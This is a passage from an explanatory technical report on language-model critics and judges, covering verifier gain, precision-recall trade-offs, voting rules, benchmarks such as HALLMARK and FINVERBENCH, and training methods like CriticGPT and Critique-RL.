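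A reference helps only if it is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's expert-checked answer, and 0.69 with a human-written reference. When the researchers edited the human answers to make them wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, lower than with an unrelated answer from another question (0.50). A developer can therefore let a model write the reference answers, as long as someone checks them.

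### When does a critic improve the answers?

A critic can be accurate and still be of little use, for instance if the answering model is nearly always right. Lu and colleagues therefore compare critics by verifier gain, the precision of the critic minus the accuracy of the answering model. With b for that accuracy (the base rate), r for recall and a for the false acceptance rate, the precision formula from the first section gives

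gain = b × (1 − b) × (r − a) / (b × r + (1 − b) × a)

The denominator is the share of all answers that the critic accepts. The gain is zero if the critic accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and it shrinks as b approaches 0 or 1. For a critic with recall 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.3, the gain is 25 percentage points if half of the answers are correct, but only about 6 points if a stronger model gets 90% of them right. If the stronger model's errors are also harder to catch and the false acceptance rate rises to 0.8, the gain falls to 1 point.

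Verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts. To test how well it predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues paired 12 answering models with 12 critics and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. The pairs with larger predicted gains improved more, and predicted and actual gains matched more closely with ten attempts than with three.

The full study covered 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks. It compared critics judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Critics gained least when judging their own answers and most when judging those from other families. Stronger problem-solvers did not gain more from judging their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

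Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the critic's tendency, noted in the first section, to accept wrong answers that resemble its own. They measured this resemblance by comparing numerical representations of the models' solutions, and found that greater similarity also went with smaller gains when the models came from different families.

The other explanation is that some models have already checked their work before the critic sees it, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but it is consistent with the small gains that Qwen3 and DeepSeek got from judging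 themselves. The effects of post-training, the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and reason, also fit this explanation. For both Qwen families, post-training reduced the gain from self-judgement and increased the gain from judging other families.

The comparison probably overstates how much a critic favours its own answers. When a strong model judges itself, the base rate of correct answers is high, which leaves less room for gain. When it judges other families, many of the models are weaker. The false acceptance rate avoids this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. But Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' errors are harder to catch, so a strong critic judging itself still has a harder task.

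Krumdick and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because largely the same models wrote the answers on both sides. On average, a judge was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference. A critic from another model family is therefore a sensible choice, though the benefit may be smaller than Lu and colleagues' averages suggest.

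The larger gains on Sudoku and mathematics did not extend to matrix multiplication, although that task is also exact and mechanical. To check a matrix product, the critic had to do much the same calculation as the answering model.

Since critics catch more of a weak model's errors, a small answering model with a good critic can sometimes perform almost as well as a larger one. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between the two models shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Over all problems in a subject area, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

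Replacing the critic with a larger one helped less reliably. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similarly small gains, about ten points at most, on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong answering models.

### Finding errors in papers and judging research proposals in 2026

Newer models have become much better at finding some kinds of error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) wanted to check 1,000 economics papers that AI had written for their project on policy evaluation. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they classified research errors in a scheme called CRED and built a benchmark of papers with planted errors. The main score is error-detection recall, the share of these errors that a critic finds. For papers with one error each, recall was about 30% for the first reasoning models, 18 months earlier. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in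 July a model called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cheapest way to find half of the errors cost about 90 times less than it had a year earlier.

Recall does not measure how many false alarms a critic raises, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately by having an expert judge the reported errors. They did this for an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the highest recall when they chose it, so the precision result and the 99% recall describe different models. If Codex 5.6 Sol finds more errors partly because it objects more often, its precision could be lower than the earlier model's.

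The 99% also applies only to papers with a single error of a kind that CRED covers. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, which is likely in a poor paper. The critics' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

Models did far worse at judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

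Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. Both came out after Fable 5, so newer models were not reliably better. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test cannot rank the models reliably, but it does show that none of them came close to the researchers' level of agreement.

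The models fall short partly because they apply the wrong criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and both researchers and models were told not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models often did anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, much closer to the researchers' score. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

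CRED and *TASTE* differ most in what counts as a right answer. A planted error is in the paper whether or not anyone notices it, whereas a *TASTE* label records one researcher's preference, and researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% to weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Reading the proposal more carefully can't settle either kind of disagreement. A critic can compare a paper's claims with its methods and results, but a proposed experiment has no results yet.

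The scores also measure different things. A critic can raise its recall on CRED by reporting more errors, but being stricter doesn't help on *TASTE*, where it has to choose one of two proposals. CRED defines the errors in advance, while the *TASTE* researchers had a scoring guide but still had to weigh each proposal's strengths and weaknesses themselves.

One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to judge the proposals. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 was the only model that improved consistently with longer reasoning, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. More time and better information might therefore raise both the models' scores and the researchers'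 agreement.

Even when an answer is definitely right or wrong, current critics can fall well short of the CRED result. In the first section's results, Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, and Claude Opus 5.5, without an answer key, rejected many correct answers about solar cells. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a strong model's own mistakes, which tend to fit the reasoning around them. A high CRED score is therefore good evidence that a critic can find known kinds of error in a paper, but weaker evidence that it will catch the errors in a strong model's own work.

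## Why does a critic gain precision at the cost of recall?

A critic that scores answers will usually give some wrong answers higher scores than some correct ones. No threshold can then separate the two groups completely, and a higher threshold removes correct answers along with wrong ones. Suppose that a critic gives these scores to 100 correct and 100 wrong answers:

| Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
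|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 5 |

If the critic accepts every answer that scores at or above the threshold, raising the threshold one step at a time has these effects:

| Threshold | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 65 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 35 | 71% | 85% |
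| 0.7 | 65 | 15 | 81% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 35 | 5 | 88% | 35% |

Raising the threshold can never increase recall, because it only removes answers from the accepted set. Precision rises here because each step removes a group with a smaller share of correct answers than the group that stays. Later steps also remove more correct answers for each wrong one, and the last step removes 30 correct answers along with 10 wrong ones.

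Raising the threshold does not always raise precision. Suppose the critic also scores 15 wrong answers at 0.9 because they are well argued. At a threshold of 0.7 it accepts 65 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, for a precision of 68%. At 0.9 it accepts 35 correct and 20 wrong, and precision falls to 64%. A higher threshold improves precision only if the answers it removes are less often correct than all the answers accepted at the lower threshold.

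Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a related result for systems that submit the highest-scoring candidate. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the submitted answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. That share can be lower than the precision of a critic that accepts more freely. On MATH-500, which contains competition problems, picking the answer that an ensemble of critics scored highest was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, picking the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call. The ensemble and the judges differ in other ways, so the top of the score range may not explain the whole gap.

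### A stricter critic or a better one?

Each threshold gives one operating point, and these points form a curve of recall against the false acceptance rate. Changing the threshold moves a critic along its curve, while a better critic has a different curve because its scores for correct and wrong answers overlap less. Comparing two critics at the same recall or the same false acceptance rate shows whether one is better or just has a different threshold. For example, a second critic that accepts 85 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones is better than the critic in the tables, which accepts 35 wrong answers at the same recall and has a recall of only 65% at the same false acceptance rate.

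*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses this method to choose a critic that checks whether a source supports the claim citing it. The paper compares critics at the same catch rate, finds that they separate supported from unsupported claims about equally well, and chooses a 3-billion-parameter model because that model runs locally.

Without such a comparison, a shift in scores can look like a loss of ability. As the previous section showed, critics accept more wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. Iyengar tested this on 19 reward models, which are critics that output a number. For 16 of them, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then reset the threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers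 passed. With the new thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to both the right and wrong answers of the larger model, but could still tell them apart about as well as they could for the smaller model.

### Where prompted critics start

A critic that writes a one-word verdict has no threshold to adjust, but it still has an operating point, which depends on its training and prompt and varies widely between critics.

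Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied feedback that language models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts marked each comment from six of these models as valid or invalid, and 14 models judged the comments as critics. Most of the critics accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The strictest critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

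Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, found the opposite tendency in models checking financial statements. Panda altered one figure in copies of statements from 43 large US companies. The models used the same checklist of accounting relationships to decide whether each statement was consistent. The main comparison covers 43 clean statements and 62 with an error. A false alarm here, or false rejection, means the model rejects a correct statement.

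| Model | Altered statements flagged | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Seven of the 14 models flagged everything, so they caught every error, but their flags could not distinguish errors from correct work. Being newer did not prevent this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the seven, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms.

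Sonnet 4's perfect score overstates its ability. The altered figures often had decimals, such as $534.66 million, in accounts that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes pointed to those decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Sonnet 4 caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. Because the test had only 43 clean statements, the model's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

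To find out why models rejected clean accounts, Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms. In 39 of them the arithmetic was correct, but the model had mistaken a harmless difference for an error. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and objected that the accounts gave total current assets as $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items such as prepaid expenses, which the abbreviated statement left out. For Amazon, it subtracted tax from pre-tax income and got $60.9 billion instead of the reported net income of $77.7 billion, because the statement left out other kinds of income. A calculator would not have prevented either false alarm, because GPT-4.1's mistake was failing to recognise that the list of items was incomplete.

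The checklist probably encouraged this mistake, since it described simple sums without saying that some items might be missing. Panda wrote a second prompt that warns about omitted items but did not test it across the models, so we don't know how many false alarms it would prevent. Panda concludes that the main difficulty is calibration (knowing when not to object) rather than detecting errors. The verdicts only partly support this. Llama 4 Scout flagged altered and clean statements at almost the same rate, so its verdicts barely distinguished them. A model that flags everything may still have some ability to tell the statements apart, but we can't determine that from its yes-or-no verdicts.

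### Stricter instructions and internal steering

The simplest way to make a critic stricter is to tell it to check more, but the extra checks can make it reject correct work. This happened in Panda's study, which used an ordinary program instead of a language model. With 15 accounting rules that always held in the clean data, the program caught 52.8% of the errors in the full benchmark and raised no false alarms. With 30 rules, some of which involved items missing from the statements, it caught every error but also rejected every clean statement.

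*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how prompt wording affects language models that check bibliographies for invented references and wrong details, such as swapped authors or a slightly altered title. On a sample of 150 references, switching between four versions of the prompt changed the same model's false rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the four models tested. This suggests that wording mostly moves a critic along its trade-off curve between catching bad references and accepting genuine ones, although a proper test would compare the prompts at the same catch rate. Smaller models still rejected many genuine references after automatic prompt optimisation.

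Instead of changing the prompt, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the model's internal activations. They inserted a mistake such as "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's reasoning. The model often carried the mistake through to the end of its reasoning, but then gave the right final answer anyway. They compared its activations while it wrote these answers with its activations in ordinary runs on the same questions, and called the average difference, v, the "critique vector". They then added this vector to the activations h at one layer while the model looked for errors in other solutions:

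steered h = h + α × v

A positive α makes the model more critical and a negative one makes it less critical. On ProcessBench, where a model must name the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or say that there is none, setting α to 1 raised the share of errors found by about 5 percentage points in all four models tested. On BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of logical reasoning tasks, the same setting raised the share Qwen3-4B found from 52% to 56%. Some models, including Qwen3-4B, also began to mark a few correct solutions as wrong, but F1 still rose.

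A higher F1 does not prove that the curve improved. In the invented example, F1 rises from 67% at a threshold of 0.1 to 77% at 0.5 and then falls to 50% at 0.9, all with the same critic. A model that starts out too lenient can therefore raise its F1 just by becoming stricter. The task itself provides better evidence, because the model must name the wrong step and so gains little from objecting at random. Steering probably did more than move the threshold, but Phan and colleagues did not compare it with a stricter prompt that wrongly rejected the same number of correct solutions.

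### Can stated confidence serve as a threshold?

If a critic states its confidence with each verdict, a user could ignore the verdicts it is least sure of. Kim and colleagues tested this on the main development set of *HALLMARK*, which has 513 genuine references and 606 faulty ones. For each model, they removed the least confident tenth of its verdicts and measured how many genuine references it rejected among the rest.

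| Model | Faulty references caught | Genuine references rejected | Genuine references rejected, least confident tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 69.9% |

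Removing the doubtful verdicts helped the two Claude models considerably but left a tenth of the references for someone else to check. It helped most of the other models very little. DeepSeek-V3.2's confidence scores were particularly poor at separating faulty references from genuine ones. Given one of each, they ranked the faulty one as more suspect only about 61% of the time, compared with 93% for Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for guessing.

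The table also shows the difference between a stricter critic and a better one. Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught almost the same share of the faulty references, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected more than four times as many genuine ones, so Opus 4.7 is the better of the two on this task. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected fewer genuine references than Opus 4.7 but missed half of the faulty ones, and one point per model is not enough to show which of these two has the better curve.

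Even a carefully chosen operating point may not last. Kim and colleagues ran the two Claude models through an outside provider in May 2026 and again in September. Opus 4.7's false rejection rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% and Sonnet 4.6's from 12.7% to 16.1%, although the model names had not changed. Anyone who relies on a hosted critic would need to remeasure its error rates periodically.

### Why repeated votes help so little

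Taking a majority vote can reduce both error rates at once if the votes are independent, so it can improve the precision-recall curve itself, while changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve. If three independent critics each accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, their majority vote would accept 97.2% of correct answers and 10.4% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, precision would rise from 82% to 90% and recall from 90% to 97.2%.

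In practice, the votes are far from independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models repeatedly choose the better of two responses in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. They measured the correlation between the errors of repeated votes, where 0 means the votes are independent and 1 means every vote repeats the first. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

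With independent votes, this model's accuracy would have fallen to about 43% with five votes, because a majority amplifies whatever most votes favour, right or wrong. The correlation protected it from that loss, just as it deprives better judges of the expected gain. Yang and colleagues could predict the results well by giving each pair its own probability q that a vote on it is right. They drew q from a beta distribution with these parameters, where p is the accuracy of a single vote:

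q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and nearly every q is close to 0 or 1. The judge is then almost always right about some pairs and almost always wrong about others, so asking again changes little. On LLMBar, this model's predictions were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points. Combining judges from different families did not make their errors independent. These judges compared pairs of responses, but the same reasoning applies to critics that accept or reject single answers.

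Iyengar gives the exact condition under which more votes make precision worse. Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k votes accepts a correct answer, and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one, with k odd. Compared with one vote, k votes lower precision exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

This means that voting increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. The condition follows from the odds formula in the first section. The result applies to candidates for a single question, which the proof assumes are independent. It holds in the limit of many candidates, because with only a few, extra votes also affect how often the critic accepts nothing.

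In Iyengar's example, 60% of the wrong answers are persuasive and win each vote with probability 0.75, while the rest win it with probability 0.05. A single vote accepts 47% of the wrong answers. Three votes accept about 51%, and the figure approaches 60% with very many votes because the persuasive answers then almost always win a majority. If 90% of the correct answers win every vote and the other 10% win none, adding votes doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted. When 40% of all answers are correct, precision therefore falls from 56.1% with one vote to about 54% with three and 50% with very many.

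However, precision can rise even when the critic accepts more wrong answers. If every correct answer instead wins each vote with probability 0.6, the critic accepts 60% of correct answers with a single vote and all of them with a very large number of votes. Precision then rises from 46.0% to 52.6%.

Iyengar checked the condition against the recorded verdicts of eight language-model judges, treating each vote as a call to one of the eight at random. Going from one vote to nine had these effects:

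| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which precision fell | 61% | at most 14% |
| Average precision per question | 71.7% to 71.8% | 56.9% to 63.8% |

On GPQA, voting reduced both kinds of error. With 64 candidates per question, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly confirmed the mistake. Precision fell on most questions but hardly changed on average, so the eight extra votes per answer mainly wasted computation.

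### Letting a minority reject an answer

Most of the 14 critics in *Beyond Consensus* were too lenient, so a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore counted a comment as invalid if at least four critics objected. This minority veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. It was also much less sensitive than the majority vote to missing verdicts, which affected 9.7% of the judgements because critics often failed to follow the required format.

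A majority vote and a veto differ only in how many objections they require, so switching from one to the other moves the panel along its precision-recall curve. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 critics, so no voting rule could catch those. Even a veto by any single critic would catch at most 74% of the invalid comments, and it could reject as many as 42% of the valid ones.

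Most of the comments that the four-critic veto rejects are valid. Out of 1,000 comments, about 75 would be invalid. The veto would catch 23 of them and wrongly reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones, raising precision from 92.5% to about 94.5%. Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. For that purpose, the 52 invalid comments the veto accepts nearly offset the 42 valid ones it rejects, so it accepts about 93.5% of comments when 92.5% are valid. After the researchers had repaired many of the missing verdicts, the veto's largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. They needed human labels to find that four was the best number of objections.

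They got better estimates by correcting for the critics' error rates. In the first section's notation, a critic accepts a share b × r + (1 − b) × a of the comments. Solving for b, the true share of valid comments, gives

b = (share accepted − a) / (r − a)

If a critic with recall r = 0.96 and false acceptance rate a = 0.75 accepts 94.5% of a model's comments, the corrected estimate is about 93%. The correction divides by r − a, which is only 0.21 for such a lenient critic, so an error of one percentage point in the share accepted becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimate.

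Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting the rates of all 14 critics and all 14 answering models together, using a regression anchored to the human labels. With labels for five answering models, the largest error on the sixth was 1.2 points on average. Without any labels it was 15.8 points, worse than the simple voting rules. The regression assumes that each critic has the same error rates for every answering model, which conflicts with the previous section's evidence. The test was only a weak check of this assumption, because five of the six labelled models had similar shares of valid comments (92.8% to 95.4%). The method also corrects only the average and does not identify which comments are invalid.

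### Adding evidence

Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off when they combined database searches instead of critics' votes. They looked up each reference in *HALLMARK* in three databases of publications and applied three rules to the same results:

| Rule for rejecting a reference | Faulty references caught | Genuine references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from at least one database | 83.5% | 72.9% |
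| Missing from at least two | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Missing from all three | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Many genuine papers are missing from one database or another, so a single failed search is weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist. Language models with search tools tended to treat it as proof. With access to a reference-checking program, Sonnet 4.6 caught 99.0% of the faulty references but rejected 43.1% of the genuine ones, more than three times as many as without the program.

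Kim and colleagues got a much better result by using the same kind of evidence more carefully. The program first checked every reference for details that contradicted the database record, as well as for missing records. Sonnet 4.6 then judged only the 237 of 1,119 references that the program could not settle. This combination also caught 99.0% of the faulty references but rejected just 3.7% of the genuine ones. False rejections fell by more than 90% at the same catch rate, so the combination improved the trade-off between precision and recall rather than just making the critic more or less strict. The gain may not be as large on other collections of references, because Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark.

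## How are critics fine-tuned, and which errors does the training favour?

Fine-tuning changes the critic model itself, whereas prompts, thresholds and votes change only how a developer uses it. The training adjusts the model's parameters so that it does better on an objective, such as matching a label, copying a person's critique or earning a reward. The objective also affects which error the critic makes more often, because many objectives penalise one error more than the other, sometimes without the developer intending it.

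### Training on labelled answers

The simplest recipe treats judging as classification. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used it at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to pick the best of many answers to grade-school problems. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to solve such problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key. Each training example therefore contained a problem, a solution and a label y of 1 or 0. The critic gave a probability p that the solution was correct, and training reduced the squared error

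(p − y)²

Suppose the critic gives a score of p to training solutions that look alike to it, and a share q of them are correct. Its average loss on them is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The critic therefore learns how often similar solutions were correct in training, so its scores depend on the training set's mix of correct and wrong solutions. This critic gave a new estimate after every token, and in one correct solution it began unsure and grew confident as the working went on. Cobbe and colleagues think the early uncertainty probably came from training on a large share of wrong solutions.

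Labels based on the final answer also mark a solution as correct when flawed reasoning happens to reach the right number, which trains the critic to accept some bad solutions. It doesn't always accept them, and in another example it gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but faulty reasoning. The label made this a false rejection, although a teacher might well have agreed with the low score.

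Critics that estimated whether a solution was correct after every token did better than critics that gave one estimate at the end, perhaps because this encouraged them to follow the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. With enough training problems, a 6-billion-parameter model whose critic chose among 100 solutions slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. However, a small critic paired with a large answering model did much better than a large critic paired with a small one. Cobbe and colleagues therefore suspected that the critic often relied on fairly coarse heuristics.

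### Imitating human critiques

A label marks an answer as wrong without explaining why. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid people to write critiques of summaries and trained models to reproduce them. In one example, a model was asked for the setting of a story about a king and answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The person writing the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, Minecraft. The training loss was computed only on the words of the human critique, with the passage, question and answer as context.

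This training rewards finding fault, because every critique in the training data describes a flaw. The model will therefore write a critique of even a perfect answer if asked. Saunders and colleagues also trained the same model on a separate yes-or-no question, whether an answer has a flaw, and used the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score, so a high score is a reason to reject the answer.

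People found a flaw in most of the summaries, so most of the labels were "Yes". Even with the best models, only slightly over 30% of summaries had no flaw that people could find. For four artificial tasks, including addition, Saunders and colleagues balanced the data instead. They used 100,000 yes-or-no examples, exactly half with wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers.

The model's yes-or-no score was better than its written critiques at picking the stronger of two answers for summaries and logic puzzles, while the critiques were better for addition and reading comprehension. A model can therefore give some sign that an answer is poor without being able to explain the problem. The critiques still helped human reviewers, who found 45% of the flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in summaries when they could see the critiques, and 27% when they could not.

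### Rewarding the critique people prefer

Imitation limits a critic to the kind of critique a person would write. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own critiques and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. CriticGPT quotes, or "highlights", parts of the code and comments on the problem in each, rather than accepting or rejecting the whole program.

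Most of CriticGPT's training examples came from tampering, in which contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They tried to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked three model critiques alongside their own description. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to maximise its score. The contractors' instructions favoured critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, so the reward combined missed bugs and false claims in a single judgement of quality.

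Accuracy seems to have mattered a lot in that judgement. After reinforcement learning, the critic was more conservative than ChatGPT. Its objections were much more often right, but it could be less comprehensive on bugs that people had found in ordinary ChatGPT code. It also tended to miss kinds of bug that contractors had rarely inserted. McAleese and colleagues partly blame its smaller training budget. In this work, errors are the positives, so high precision means few invented problems. A version of ChatGPT trained on a more similar budget had both lower precision and lower recall than CriticGPT, so the training improved the critic as well as making it more cautious.

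To recover some of the missing recall, McAleese and colleagues added a search when the critic is used. It forces the model to begin a new highlight, samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats this for four rounds, giving 28 critiques in all. The program then picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The modifier is the drop in score that one more highlight is worth. Three invented critiques show its effect:

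| Critique | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| Long | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **3.2** |

In the experiments, four settings of the modifier gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four and five highlights, and the setting with an average of four became the standard. Longer critiques were more often comprehensive but also more often contained a trivial complaint or an invented bug. To see why, suppose that each highlight independently has a 30% chance of catching a particular bug and a 20% chance of being invented. Going from two highlights to five then raises the chance of catching the bug from 51% to 83%, but also raises the chance of at least one invented problem from 36% to 67%. The real trade-off may be worse, since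 the later highlights are probably weaker.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance of precision and recall would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT could achieve a better balance than the model alone, mostly by deleting some of its comments. In another test, they ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

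### Rewarding a successful revision

Ranking critiques takes a lot of human work. Where an answer key exists, a program can instead reward the critic if its feedback leads to a correct answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this reward alone can leave the critic poor at judging whether a solution is correct. In its setup, an answering model solves a mathematics problem, the critic judges the solution and suggests changes, and the answering model then revises its solution. Only the critic learns during this stage.

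Three rewards based on the revised answer each made the critic better at judging either correct or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. The first gave 1 for a correct revised answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second subtracted the original answer's score, so it was nonzero only when the revision changed whether the answer was correct. Both made the critic too conservative. It learned not to disturb correct answers but improved little at getting wrong ones fixed. The third gave 1.0 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. This made the critic too aggressive, so it prompted more corrections but continued to spoil correct answers.

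A simple model accounts for both patterns. Let p be the chance that the original answer is correct, g the chance that an objection leads the answering model to fix a wrong answer, and h the chance that it leads the model to spoil a correct one. Suppose also that the answer stays the same if the critic approves it. Under the plain revision reward, approving earns p on average, and objecting earns p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g. Approving is better when p exceeds

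g / (g + h)

If the answering model is poor at fixing mistakes, with g = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the critic earns most by approving any answer with more than a 25% chance of being correct, because recognising an error earns nothing if the answering model can't fix it. Subtracting the original score doesn't change this cut-off, since that score is the same whatever the critic writes. The third reward replaces h in the formula with 0.2 × h, which raises the cut-off to about 63%, so the critic should object to many answers that are probably correct. None of these cut-offs comes from rewarding the accuracy of the verdict itself.

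Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first gives a reward of 1 if the critic's verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the revision. The second adds a reward for a correct revision, keeps a smaller reward for the verdict, and penalises the critic for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for critics with 7 billion parameters. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K grade-school problems and AQuA multiple-choice algebra questions. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward only the revision. The first row shows the score for always giving the more common verdict, calculated from the answering model's accuracy.

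| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
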